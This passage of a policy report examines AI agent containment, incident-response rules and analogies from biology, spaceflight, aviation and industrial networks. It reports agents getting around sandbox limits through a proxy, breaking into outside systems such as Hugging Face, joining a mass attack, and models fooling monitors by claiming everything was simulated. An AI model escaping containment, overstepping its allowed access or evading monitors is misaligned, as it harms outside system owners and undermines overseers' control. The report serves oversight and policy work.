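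OpenAI scored highest because it had stopped work several times after incidents and explained what had to happen before it restarted, even though it had no formal public plan for the next incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher and now Guidelight's chief scientist, linked the higher mark to the Hugging Face break-in. The method is awkward because a company can gain marks by having a serious accident and handling it in public. Anthropic's score also suffered because the company did not report its own August pauses until after the scores came out.

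OpenAI replied that it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending work or taking a model offline, and has used it. That was true, but in September its staff were still confused about whether to stop a run that had reached the internet, so a written plan might have helped them as much as it would have helped outside assessors.

### Ten practices from US agencies

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, deals with containment much more directly. The three are the government's standards institute, signals intelligence agency and civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order requires that term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov explains in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

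The agencies define a control incident as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the ten practices that the agencies recommend:

1. **Technical controls.** Give agents only the access their task needs. Where possible, use infrastructure once and discard it, and limit network access to a strict allowlist. Send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.
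2. **Readiness.** Run drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and bring in independent auditors. Start or resume a run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.
3. **Monitoring.** Watch the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, and place "canaries" that reveal an agent outside its bounds.
4. **Protecting the monitors.** Keep agents away from monitoring software and logs, and attack the monitors to find their faults.
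5. **Evidence.** Keep the weights, logs and refused tool calls that investigators will need, and have people verify the key facts.
6. **Shutdown.** Automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials they reached.
7. **Recovery.** Before restarting, check that every barrier works and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
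8. **Affected parties.** Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target.
9. **Government.** Make the reports the law requires, then voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses.
10. **The public.** Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

The practices are voluntary, and the agencies set no capability threshold for them. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It recommends an allowlist only "where possible", so developers can decide for themselves whether one would be too inconvenient. The National Law Review article nevertheless predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. That could give the guidance some force in contracts, insurance and lawsuits.

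People will probably disagree about what counts as "uninstructed". The agencies don't count an action as uninstructed if an attacker's planted instructions caused it, so the leak from Claude Cowork would not be a control incident. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real target with the same name as its fictional one is harder to classify. A developer could claim that the model was following instructions, but the better reading is that the operator had authorised an attack only on the practice target.

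A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga raises another objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The guidance is for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, but by the co-founder's count, about half of the incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The criticism is a little too strong, since two of the practices require developers to accept reports from outsiders and to notify them. But the practices don't help a company recognise that an intruder is an AI agent, and they set no deadline for notifying the company. TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

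The Mitiga executive also argues that developers should monitor the accounts and access tokens an agent uses, which the agencies don't list among the layers to watch. The executive has an interest in saying so, but the advice is good because the company that receives an agent's requests keeps its own log of them, which the agent has much less chance to alter.

NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, possibly adding a part on malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

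Companies also need to warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, distinguished incident reporting from information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a NIST workshop in May. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government authority, while information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Information sharing would have been useful when Irregular's faulty environments affected several developers at once.

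### Binding duties in Europe and the United States

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The cybersecurity duty protects the model and the infrastructure it runs on, so it is closer to RAND's security levels than to a limit on what an agent may access.

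Companies can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The code goes further by treating a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages its developer as an insider threat, and by requiring sandboxes as one of the defences. Signatories must also define risk tiers based on what a model can do. If they learn that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, they must send a first report within five days.

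It isn't clear that the 2026 cases fall under Article 55. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include serious harm to health or property, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Copying private data from Hugging Face might qualify under the last of these, but a homicide tip caught by a spam filter almost certainly would not. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that the exemption covers the unreleased research model in the break-in, though the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had customers. A regulator could reply that breaking into a working company counts as real-world conditions.

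In late August TNW reported that no European authority had publicly said it had been notified of these cases, and that the unit enforcing the rules had about 36 people. A short reporting deadline also helps little if it starts only when the developer learns of an incident, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August.

In the United States, state laws give the companies' own frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Illinois' SB 315 also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can hold a company only to what the law and the framework require, so a company that makes a precise promise about network access takes on a legal risk it could avoid with a vague one.

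Coverage of internal use is also patchy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for the Californian and European rules, applies to models it has released, but to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

### Which rules would have covered the July tests

The table compares how the rules handle containment. The exceptions column covers permission for a specific action, such as letting a test environment contact the internet.

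| Rule | Does it require containment? | When does it apply? | Who may grant an exception? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Partly; it requires safeguards against misaligned models but leaves the choice open | High cyber ability with large-scale internal use; Critical ability during development | No named person | An internal safety group and a board committee; outside testers when feasible |
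| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Mostly indirectly, through risk reports | When a model could contribute to catastrophic harm | No named person; executives approve the reports | External reviewers; outside testers "as appropriate" |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Partly, through an early plan for misaligned models | At set capability thresholds | No named person; internal councils approve responses | Internal councils; outside testers "as appropriate" |
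| The US agencies' ten practices | Yes, but voluntarily | Highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision | The developer, wherever it judges a control impossible | Independent auditors whom the developer chooses |
| Article 55 and the code of practice | Partly; the code requires sandboxes against a model copying itself out | Models with systemic risk | No procedure for single connections | The AI Office; independent evaluators under the code |
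| California's and Illinois' laws | Only as far as the developer's framework does | Large frontier developers | The developer, by revising its framework | An annual auditor in Illinois |

OpenAI's framework may have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. If the company rated the models High in cybersecurity and counted a test with about 1,200 agents as large-scale internal use, it needed safeguards against misalignment. But it could have argued that a test isn't deployment. The stricter duty during development would have applied only if the models were rated Critical. RAND's standard is meant to prevent the theft of model weights, which nobody was attempting, so any help it gave would have been incidental.

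If the US agencies' practices had existed at the time and OpenAI had followed them, they would have covered nearly every stage. The agents' use of the proxy to get around limits in May was probably already a control incident by the agencies' definition. The sixth practice would have meant stopping the run in June, when staff let it continue. The seventh would have required OpenAI to show, before restarting on 7 July, that its new controls would have caught what the agents had done.

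A developer could still have followed the advice about a monitored gateway and felt safe, because the package proxy was also a gateway. The agencies separately state that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which OpenAI did not assume.

Irregular's tests also fall under the agencies' guidance, which covers organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them. Checking the allowlist before the first run, and not only before a restart, would have revealed the open connection. The company frameworks are poorly suited to these tests because their thresholds depend on what a model can do, while the fault was in how a contractor had set up a network. The harm was also far below catastrophic. The UK AI Security Institute's connected test might have been acceptable under the allowlist advice, because a tester who wants realistic conditions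 can say that a strict list isn't possible.

### What an assessor inside the company could inspect

Outsiders usually test a model through the same kind of connection that customers use. These tests can show what the model is able to do, but they reveal nothing about the proxy beside its sandbox. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work in the company's offices and get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work.

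Suppose a developer's written policy is that every agent runs in a sandbox and can contact only a package proxy. An assessor could start by listing the agents that are actually running and checking whether any are outside a sandbox. The assessor could then compare the firewall's settings with the policy and ask for a record of every exception, including who approved it, the reason and the end date. Interviews with researchers could show how they get an exception when they are in a hurry. Finally, the assessor could have a model try to break out while the company's monitors are running, and see who responds.

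At OpenAI, that kind of inspection might have found that many agents shared one credential for the proxy. It might also have found that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't heard about the message board, which testing the model alone would not show.

The evidence so far comes from two small pilots. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved in the break-in, but they couldn't query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly.

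The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, in Anthropic's case on a continuing basis. Charnock and colleagues also favour continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Continuous assessment suits containment particularly well because researchers change their environments so often that the findings of a three-week inspection soon go out of date. The company could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable findings, and assessors would take serious unresolved problems to the board.

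Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets, legal exposure and lost staff time. Charnock and colleagues propose addressing these concerns with supervised access, vetting and terms agreed in advance, which other industries already use. The weak point is the assessors' independence, because an AI company chooses them and can decline to invite them back. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have a legal right of entry.

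The scope of the agreement matters as much as the access it grants. When METR ran its March pilot, an early Claude model had already broken into an outsider's machine through one of Irregular's environments. The pilot covered only Anthropic's own monitoring of internal agents, so METR had no reason to examine those environments. The minimum scope that Charnock and colleagues recommend also focuses on a developer's internal use of AI. An agreement would have to name contractors' test environments to ensure that they are covered.

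## Safety limits loosened on evidence in biology, spaceflight and aviation

Governments and AI companies have written far more about imposing containment than about when it is safe to loosen it. People in other fields have deliberately loosened safety limits, and three cases are well documented. Biologists relaxed the rules for combining DNA from different species, NASA stopped quarantining astronauts who had walked on the moon, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let twin-engine airliners fly much farther from an airport. None of these changes led to a known disaster.

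A good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was sound, because the limit may have been unnecessary or the people who loosened it may have been lucky. Five questions help to tell the difference:

1. Who decided? Somebody who gains from a looser limit may be too easily satisfied by the evidence.
2. On what evidence? Measuring the hazard directly is worth more than a few years without an accident.
3. Could the step be reversed? An authority can withdraw a permission, but it may not be able to undo what happened in the meantime.
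4. Who would have borne the harm? People who never agreed to a risk have a good claim to stricter limits.
5. Could the hazard itself search for gaps? A barrier that holds against something passive may fail against something that tries one route after another.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some researchers worried that bacteria carrying a gene from a tumour virus, or a gene for a toxin, might infect a laboratory worker and spread.

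In July 1974, a group led by biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Researchers largely observed the pause, although nobody had been hurt and no law required it. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment.

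The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then wrote detailed guidelines, which its director issued on 23 June 1976. Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute, described them that year as the result of a year and a half of intensive work by an advisory committee. They replaced the Asilomar recommendations, which would have allowed research under less strict conditions, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. NIH loosened the limits only later.

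The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory with careful working habits.
- P2 added restricted access and precautions against airborne droplets.
- P3 kept the air pressure lower than in the corridor, so that air flowed in and not out, and staff handled the organisms in ventilated cabinets.
- P4, designed for the most dangerous known germs, had sealed cabinets, airlocks and showers for people leaving.

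The guidelines also required biological containment, meaning hosts that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest grade, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and did poorly in the gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain until no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the added DNA under natural conditions. One such strain needed nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory, and bile killed it. An EK3 strain had to meet the same standard in tests on animals.

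Researchers could trade one kind of barrier for the other. To work with most primate DNA, they needed either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host. The two barriers tended to fail for different reasons. A torn glove could let bacteria out of the laboratory, but it would not help a weakened strain survive outside.

NIH then paid for experiments to find out how large the danger was. In the best-known experiment, a team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened *E. coli*. Working in a P4 laboratory, the team gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or by injection. The mice did not catch the virus. The test was deliberately severe, since a much smaller dose of the virus itself would have infected them.

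Specialists in gut infections had already reviewed the evidence on K-12 at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They concluded that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because it lacked too many of the other traits such a germ needs.

NIH made the first major revision to its guidelines in December 1978, shortly before the polyoma results appeared in print. It lowered the containment required for many experiments, and afterwards revised the guidelines about every three months. By the early 1980s, most experiments with K-12 needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice. In 1982 NIH eased the guidelines again but rejected a proposal to make them voluntary.

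The 1976 guidelines' ban on deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment lasted longer. NIH approved a field test in 1983, but a federal judge stopped it because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects. NIH could learn very little from the experiments on mice and the studies of K-12 about how a different bacterium would behave on a potato field.

### Critics who said that scientists were judging their own risks

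The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared the scientists who met at Asilomar to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. Other critics pointed out that the people writing the rules wanted to do the experiments, while laboratory workers and their neighbours would face the danger. NIH itself listed infected laboratory staff as a way hazardous agents might spread. NIH also both promoted and regulated the research, and those roles could conflict.

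The guidelines also had a large gap, because at first they bound only researchers supported by NIH (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later adopted them, but proposals to extend them to private industry did not become national law, though many companies submitted their work for review voluntarily. NIH had undertaken an environmental impact assessment, but the guidelines took effect on the day NIH announced them (1976), before the public could comment on a finished assessment.

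Defenders replied that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and delayed their own work, which people hiding a danger would not do. Nobody else knew enough to design the tests. NIH also brought in more outsiders, and from 1978 at least a fifth of each institution's safety committee had to have no other connection to the institution.

The best answer to the critics came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and appointed a board of ordinary residents whose careers didn't depend on the research. After months of testimony, the board reached much the same conclusion as the scientists and recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra precautions.

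The critics were right about the conflict of interest, but it doesn't seem to have led to a bad decision. The scientists ran experiments that could have embarrassed them, and NIH loosened the rules most for the best-studied host. The evidence was still limited, because one virus in one weakened strain could not represent every gene and host.

### Lunar quarantine

In July 1964, a conference of scientists and officials concluded that nobody could rule out life on the moon. The National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) records that the conference recommended strict quarantine of at least three weeks for returning astronauts and examination of lunar samples behind "absolute biological barriers". An advisory committee soon made this a firm requirement, and according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the lunar missions, lunar material had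 to stay in quarantine until biologists could establish that it held no organisms that threatened the earth.

In January 1966, the government created the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which made quarantine policy. Its members came from NASA, the National Academy of Sciences and the federal departments responsible for agriculture, health and wildlife. The committee's published scheme contained separate plans for releasing the astronauts, the samples, the film and the spacecraft.

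Quarantine helped raise the estimated cost of NASA's receiving laboratory from $6.5m to $9.1m, and a congressional subcommittee at first refused the money, according to the National Academies. The interagency committee certified the laboratory on 5 June 1969, less than six weeks before Apollo 11 took off.

The ocean landing was the weakest point in Apollo's quarantine. By 1965, planners wanted a splashdown procedure that would keep lunar material out of the sea. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that early in 1968, after outside scientists raised concerns, the interagency committee asked again whether contaminants could escape between the floating capsule and the quarantine trailer on the recovery ship.

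When Apollo 11 returned on 24 July 1969, its capsule drew in outside air through an open vent, and a swimmer opened the hatch and passed in isolation suits. The astronauts put them on, climbed into a raft and wiped themselves down with disinfectant. Anything floating in the cabin could have reached the Pacific before they entered quarantine. Lifting the sealed capsule onto the ship with the crew inside would have been the safest way to protect the earth. But the capsule was hot and rolling in the waves, the crew needed fresh air, and a crane might have dropped the capsule or swung it against the hull. NASA opened the capsule at sea because its quarantine guidelines put preserving human life ahead of maintaining containment.

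More leaks followed in the laboratory. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* describes a photo technician who picked up a film magazine that had fallen on the moon and found his hand covered in black dust. On 1 August a glove ruptured, and two technicians had to go into quarantine. Four days later, a leak in an autoclave, which sterilises equipment, exposed four more people.

Historians disagree about how well the quarantine worked. Degroot (2023) notes that the two most important earlier studies concluded that NASA and its partners had dealt with the threat effectively overall. A later review of the archives was much harsher, and Deccan Herald's *Cosmic Luck* reported it under a headline about the quarantine breaking down. The harsher view is more convincing because the barrier opened to the sea at the start of the procedure, so it couldn't have contained an organism that survives there.

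The evidence for ending the quarantine came from tests on the moon rocks, not from how well the barriers had worked. Laboratory staff injected lunar material into germ-free mice, tried to grow microbes and viruses from it, and exposed a range of plants and animals to it. They found nothing harmful, although some plants grew better. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that the committee let NASA release the Apollo 11 samples to scientists on 12 September. The crew had left quarantine a month earlier, 21 days after leaving the moon.

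NASA repeated the procedure for Apollo 12 and Apollo 14 (Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon). Apollo 14 went to hillier ground than the flat, dark plains of the first two landings, so its samples tested whether the earlier result held elsewhere. When no further sign of disease or organic material appeared, NASA dropped the requirement. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* cites a message of 28 April 1971 announcing the end of the quarantine, three months before Apollo 15 took off.

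Ending the lunar quarantine was a sound decision, even though the quarantine had been badly flawed. Three crews had stayed healthy, and samples from three sites had shown no sign of life. The leaks slightly strengthened the evidence that lunar dust was harmless, because more people had been exposed to it without falling ill. But the absence of an outbreak was no evidence that the barriers worked, since there was probably nothing for them to stop. Similarly, an AI developer can mistake a year without a known escape for proof that a sandbox is strong.

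The choice made at splashdown is harder to defend. The three astronauts were in immediate danger, and harm to everyone else was very unlikely. But that harm would have been worldwide and irreversible, and hardly any of the people at risk had a say.

### Twin-engine flight over oceans

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine but has to glide if both fail. American rules therefore kept these airplanes within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) traces the restriction to 1936, when operators had to show that a route had landing fields every 100 miles. Piston engines were much less reliable than the jets that later replaced them.

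The FAA loosened the limit in steps. In 1977 it allowed some flights in the Caribbean to go up to 75 minutes from an airport. Airlines wanted a longer limit because new twin-engine jets could cross the Atlantic on much less fuel than larger airplanes. Trans World Airlines began flying between Boston and Paris under a 120-minute exception in February 1985, and in June the FAA published general conditions for such flights.

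The conditions covered the airline and the rest of the airplane as well as the engines. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 hours of engine use across the worldwide fleet with the same combination of airplane and engine. Its specialists examined each significant failure and checked that the manufacturer had corrected the cause. The airline needed 12 months' experience with the airplane, and its crews had to show FAA inspectors that they could handle the loss of an engine. The airplane also needed at least three independent sources of electrical power, and fire protection in the hold that would last until it reached an airport.

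The 1985 conditions set a target of no more than one loss of both engines to unrelated causes per 100 million hours, but they did not limit how often a single engine could shut down. The FAA acknowledges in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) that it approved airplanes between 1985 and 1989 without a defined standard for engine reliability, relying instead on a "fix all problems" approach.

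The FAA added a standard in December 1988, when it extended the maximum to 180 minutes. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the thresholds were:

- for 120 minutes, about 0.05 shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine-hours, or one every 20,000 hours
- for 180 minutes, 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one every 50,000 hours.

An airplane that met only the first threshold could start at 120 minutes, with a list of repairs that should bring its rate down to 0.02. It became eligible for 180 minutes after a year in service. FAA rules still contained both figures in September 2026.

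### How likely is it that both engines fail?

At the 180-minute threshold, each engine has a 0.00002 chance of shutting down in any hour. Assuming that an airplane is always three hours from an airport during an eight-hour flight overstates the risk, since most of a real flight is closer.

1. The chance that one of the two engines shuts down is 2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032, or about one flight in 3,100.
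2. The chance that the other engine then fails during the three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.0000000192, or about one flight in 52 million.

That is 2.4 in a billion per hour of flight, about a quarter of the maximum the FAA set in 1985. The same calculation for the 120-minute threshold, with a two-hour diversion, gives 10 in a billion, the 1985 maximum.

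The calculation multiplies by the shutdown rate twice, once for each engine, so halving the rate cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA later used this to compare routes, multiplying a route's length by the average distance to an airport and by the square of the shutdown rate. If engines shut down half as often, an airplane on a route of the same length can be four times as far from an airport on average at the same risk.

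All this assumes that the two engine failures are unrelated. In 2003 the FAA said the biggest threats to long flights were shared causes of engine failure, failures that spread from one engine to another, and running out of fuel. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines after mechanics installed the same kind of part incorrectly on each one. If a shared cause stopped both engines on one flight in 10 million, that would be about five times as likely as two unrelated failures, and making each engine more reliable would hardly help. Airlines therefore don't let one person service both engines before a long flight.

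Some critics thought the whole idea was wrong. *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990) quotes the safety analyst Robert Besco's objection that the failure of one engine should not force an airplane into emergency conditions. The pilots' union, ALPA, was also wary, but it helped develop the FAA's conditions. Neither the union nor the airlines got everything they wanted.

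Extended twin-engine flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had once considered the best the industry could achieve. They fell partly because approval depended on continued maintenance and repairs, so airlines and manufacturers had to keep improving the engines to keep the long routes.

The FAA also monitors the shutdown rate of the whole fleet and can withdraw an approval, but not on the rate alone. An airline with 10 airplanes might run its engines for only 73,000 hours a year, so a single shutdown would give a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours. That is above a limit of 0.01 but could easily be bad luck, so the FAA asks why the engine failed before it decides what to do.

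### The five questions applied to AI

| Question | Recombinant DNA | Lunar quarantine | Twin-engine flight | Live internet access for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | NIH, which also funded the research | NASA, with an interagency committee | The FAA | Usually the developer |
| On what evidence? | Experiments on animals and studies of the host | Tests of lunar samples and the health of three crews | Failures across the world's fleet | Mostly the developer's own tests and incident reviews |
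| Could the step be reversed? | The rules could; the spread of an organism perhaps not | Not if a harmful organism had escaped | The approval could; a crash could not | Access can; harm to outsiders often cannot |
| Who would have borne the harm? | Laboratory staff, then the public | Potentially everyone | Passengers and crew | Owners of outside systems and people whose data they hold |
| Could the hazard search for gaps? | Only blindly, through mutation and selection | Only blindly, if it existed | No | Yes |

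Twin-engine flight is in most respects the best model for loosening limits on AI. An outside body set the conditions in advance and could withdraw permission. Gathering the evidence was also low risk, because the FAA counted engine-hours on every route. An engine failure an hour from an airport was as informative as one in mid-ocean, and much safer for the passengers.

A developer could likewise measure a model's behaviour on an offline version of the web before connecting the model to the real one. The results would be useful but weaker than the FAA's data, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, whereas an engine runs the same way over land and sea. Some of Claude's worst behaviour in 2026 also depended on its treating real systems as simulated.

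The biologists' experience also suggests that good results from letting a model fetch stored pages shouldn't automatically justify letting it submit forms anywhere on the internet. Fetching stored pages is like working in a laboratory, while submitting forms is more like releasing an organism into a field.

### What a threshold for internet access would measure

Crashes were too rare to measure, so the FAA counted engine shutdowns, even though almost all the affected airplanes landed safely. A developer could similarly count every attempt by a model to act outside its permitted scope, whether or not the sandbox stopped it. Successful break-ins are too rare to calculate a rate, and waiting for enough of them would be unacceptable.

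The count should be per 1,000 hours of agent activity, because a longer run gives an agent more time to go wrong. The developer would also need to know how often its monitors miss an attempt and how long a run continues after one. This remaining run time is like the time an airplane needs to reach an airport, because a first failure can turn into something worse during it.

Suppose a developer's agents run for a million hours a month and go out of scope 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, which is 20 times a month. If the monitors miss one in 100 of these, they miss about one every five months.

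But the two failures may share a cause, as when the same mechanic services both of a plane's engines. For example, some of Anthropic's monitors would have accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated. If the monitors miss half of the attempts for reasons like this, 10 attempts a month get past them instead of one every five months. A developer therefore has to measure how often the monitors miss the attempts that models actually make, rather than multiply two failure rates from separate tests.

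An AI developer would need to require a minimum range of tasks and websites as well as a minimum number of hours. The FAA's 250,000 engine-hours would include about five shutdowns at the 180-minute threshold. The roughly 1,200 agents that took part in OpenAI's message board could together run for 250,000 hours in less than nine days. But copies of one model working on similar tasks have the same weaknesses, and about 700 of those agents joined the same attack, so those hours would give the developer a lot of data about very few situations.

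Out-of-scope actions also vary much more in severity than engine shutdowns do. Submitting a practice form to a real website should not count the same as breaking into a company's systems. A developer could set separate limits that tolerate some minor mistakes but almost no attempts to take control of somebody else's system.

The FAA approves a combination of airplane and engine, and separately decides whether each airline can operate it. For AI, the equivalent combination would be a model, its harness and its sandbox. OpenAI estimated that its production setup made models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems, which suggests that the harness might make a large difference. A second approval would cover each company's ability to respond to alerts and stop a run, which varies even among companies using the same software.

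### Why past reliability predicts less for a new model

An engine type changes slowly, and its manufacturer records each change, so last year's shutdown rate is a good guide to next year's. AI developers release new models every few months, and each may have abilities and behaviors that the last one lacked. Newer Claude models did much better than older ones in Anthropic's Siren evaluation, but an early version of GPT-6 Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. An earlier model's record could make its successor look safer or more dangerous than it is.

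The FAA also limits the use of evidence from other airplanes. It allows experience with another airplane to reduce the number of hours required, but hours on the new airplane must still make up a significant part of the total. A good record can also lose its value when conditions change. After the FAA proposed new rules in 2003 for airplanes with three or four engines, operators argued that 35 years of safe flying made the rules unnecessary. The FAA replied in 2007 that airlines now flew over more remote regions and that some of the airports crews had relied on in emergencies had closed.

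The FAA found a way to approve a new airplane with no service record. For the Boeing 777, the manufacturer had to show that the new airplane didn't have the design flaws of earlier ones. It also had to test the airplane and its maintenance procedures thoroughly, and find and fix significant problems before approval. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), the original requirements included a test of 1,000 flight cycles (takeoffs and landings). The system for reporting and correcting problems stayed in place after the airplane entered service.

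An AI developer could do something similar by replaying every known incident with a new model, attacking its sandbox, and starting with a small amount of supervised access. These steps would catch old faults that return, but they would be much less reliable for new ones, because a more capable model may find a kind of gap that no earlier model could use. Unlike an airplane, a model can also learn what its inspectors look for, so one trained on past incidents may learn to handle those cases without becoming more careful in general.

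Building up a record also takes time. The FAA usually made an airline fly 120-minute routes for a year before it could fly 180-minute ones, but a leading AI model may be out of date within a year. Developers could use an older model with a long and varied record for work that needs the live web, and keep the newest model offline while they measure it. Airlines did much the same when they sent airplanes with proven engines across the ocean and flew newer airplanes closer to land.

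## Safety limits eroded without a decision in industrial networks and the Space Shuttle

The biologists, the quarantine committee and the FAA knew they were loosening a limit and recorded their reasons. Other limits weaken gradually. Companies that ran factories and power grids kept calling their control networks isolated while staff connected them to office networks, one useful link at a time. NASA kept launching the Space Shuttle with damage to its booster seals that the design did not allow for. People made many small decisions, some of them in writing, but nobody decided to give up the original limit.

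### How isolated plants became connected

An industrial control system reads sensors and operates machinery, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the breakers in a power grid. Companies kept these systems apart from office networks because office computers constantly exchange email and web traffic with computers outside the company. A failure in a control network can wreck a machine or injure somebody, which is more serious than the loss of data or time that usually results from an office failure.

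The control equipment also has weak built-in security. In May 2011 Sean McGurk, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, told a US House subcommittee that many of these systems were 10, 20 or 30 years old and could not take new security software. He described a 2007 experiment in which his department used purely digital means to destroy large rotating machinery of a kind that can take years to replace.

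Eric Byres, a control engineer and security specialist, explained in a 2013 column for Communications of the ACM why the separation between plant and office networks did not last. Suppose a company unplugs the cable between the two. Then a consultant sends new control instructions to fix a fault that keeps stopping production. A software firm issues an urgent security update for the program staff use to read manuals, and the laboratory sends a better recipe. The equipment manufacturer offers to diagnose problems remotely, and managers want to see production figures as they come in.

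Each request is reasonable, and the company would lose money by refusing them all. So an engineer carries the files in on a USB drive or a laptop, or somebody installs a modem or a link to the office.

By 2011, according to McGurk's testimony, his department had carried out hundreds of security assessments at private companies, and "in no case" had it found the control network separate from the company's main network. On average it found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases up to 250.

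McGurk did not explain how the department chose these companies, so the average may not apply to industry as a whole. He also didn't say how well the companies guarded each connection. But a biased sample could hardly explain why hundreds of assessments found no separate network. A plant could also reach 11 connections without much carelessness. If it added one every two years, it would take 22 years, which is within the working life of some of its equipment.

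### Stuxnet

Even a plant with no such connections can be vulnerable. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. Investigators generally believe that someone carried the software in on a removable drive, perhaps without knowing it.

Natanz blocked network traffic, but its isolation also depended on people carrying in nothing that was infected. The isolation also failed to contain the Stuxnet worm, copies of which later turned up on computers around the world.

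Stuxnet is good evidence that an air gap is not enough to protect a plant, but an air gap still helps. Researchers widely attribute the attack to governments, which put great effort into reaching one plant. A plant that only such an attacker can reach is much safer than one that any criminal can reach through the office email.

### Whether believing in the air gap did harm

Byres called the belief in isolation a "dangerous illusion". According to Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013), he said it gave equipment makers an excuse for flaws in their products and plant managers an excuse for weak security rules. In one case he cited, Siemens published a warning about flaws in one of its controllers and suggested an air gap as a remedy, then removed the advice a few months later. He also thought disconnecting the network made matters worse in one respect, because laptops and USB drives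 are harder to manage than a network link and just as easy to infect.

Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) quickly answered an earlier version of his argument by pointing out that the most sensitive control systems still used true air gaps. Other systems could use one-way gateways, which let production data out and nothing back in. Managers still get their figures, and the system keeps the main benefits of an air gap. *Common ICS Cybersecurity Myth #1* calls air gaps very effective if companies build them correctly and maintain them, but says true air gaps are no longer practical.

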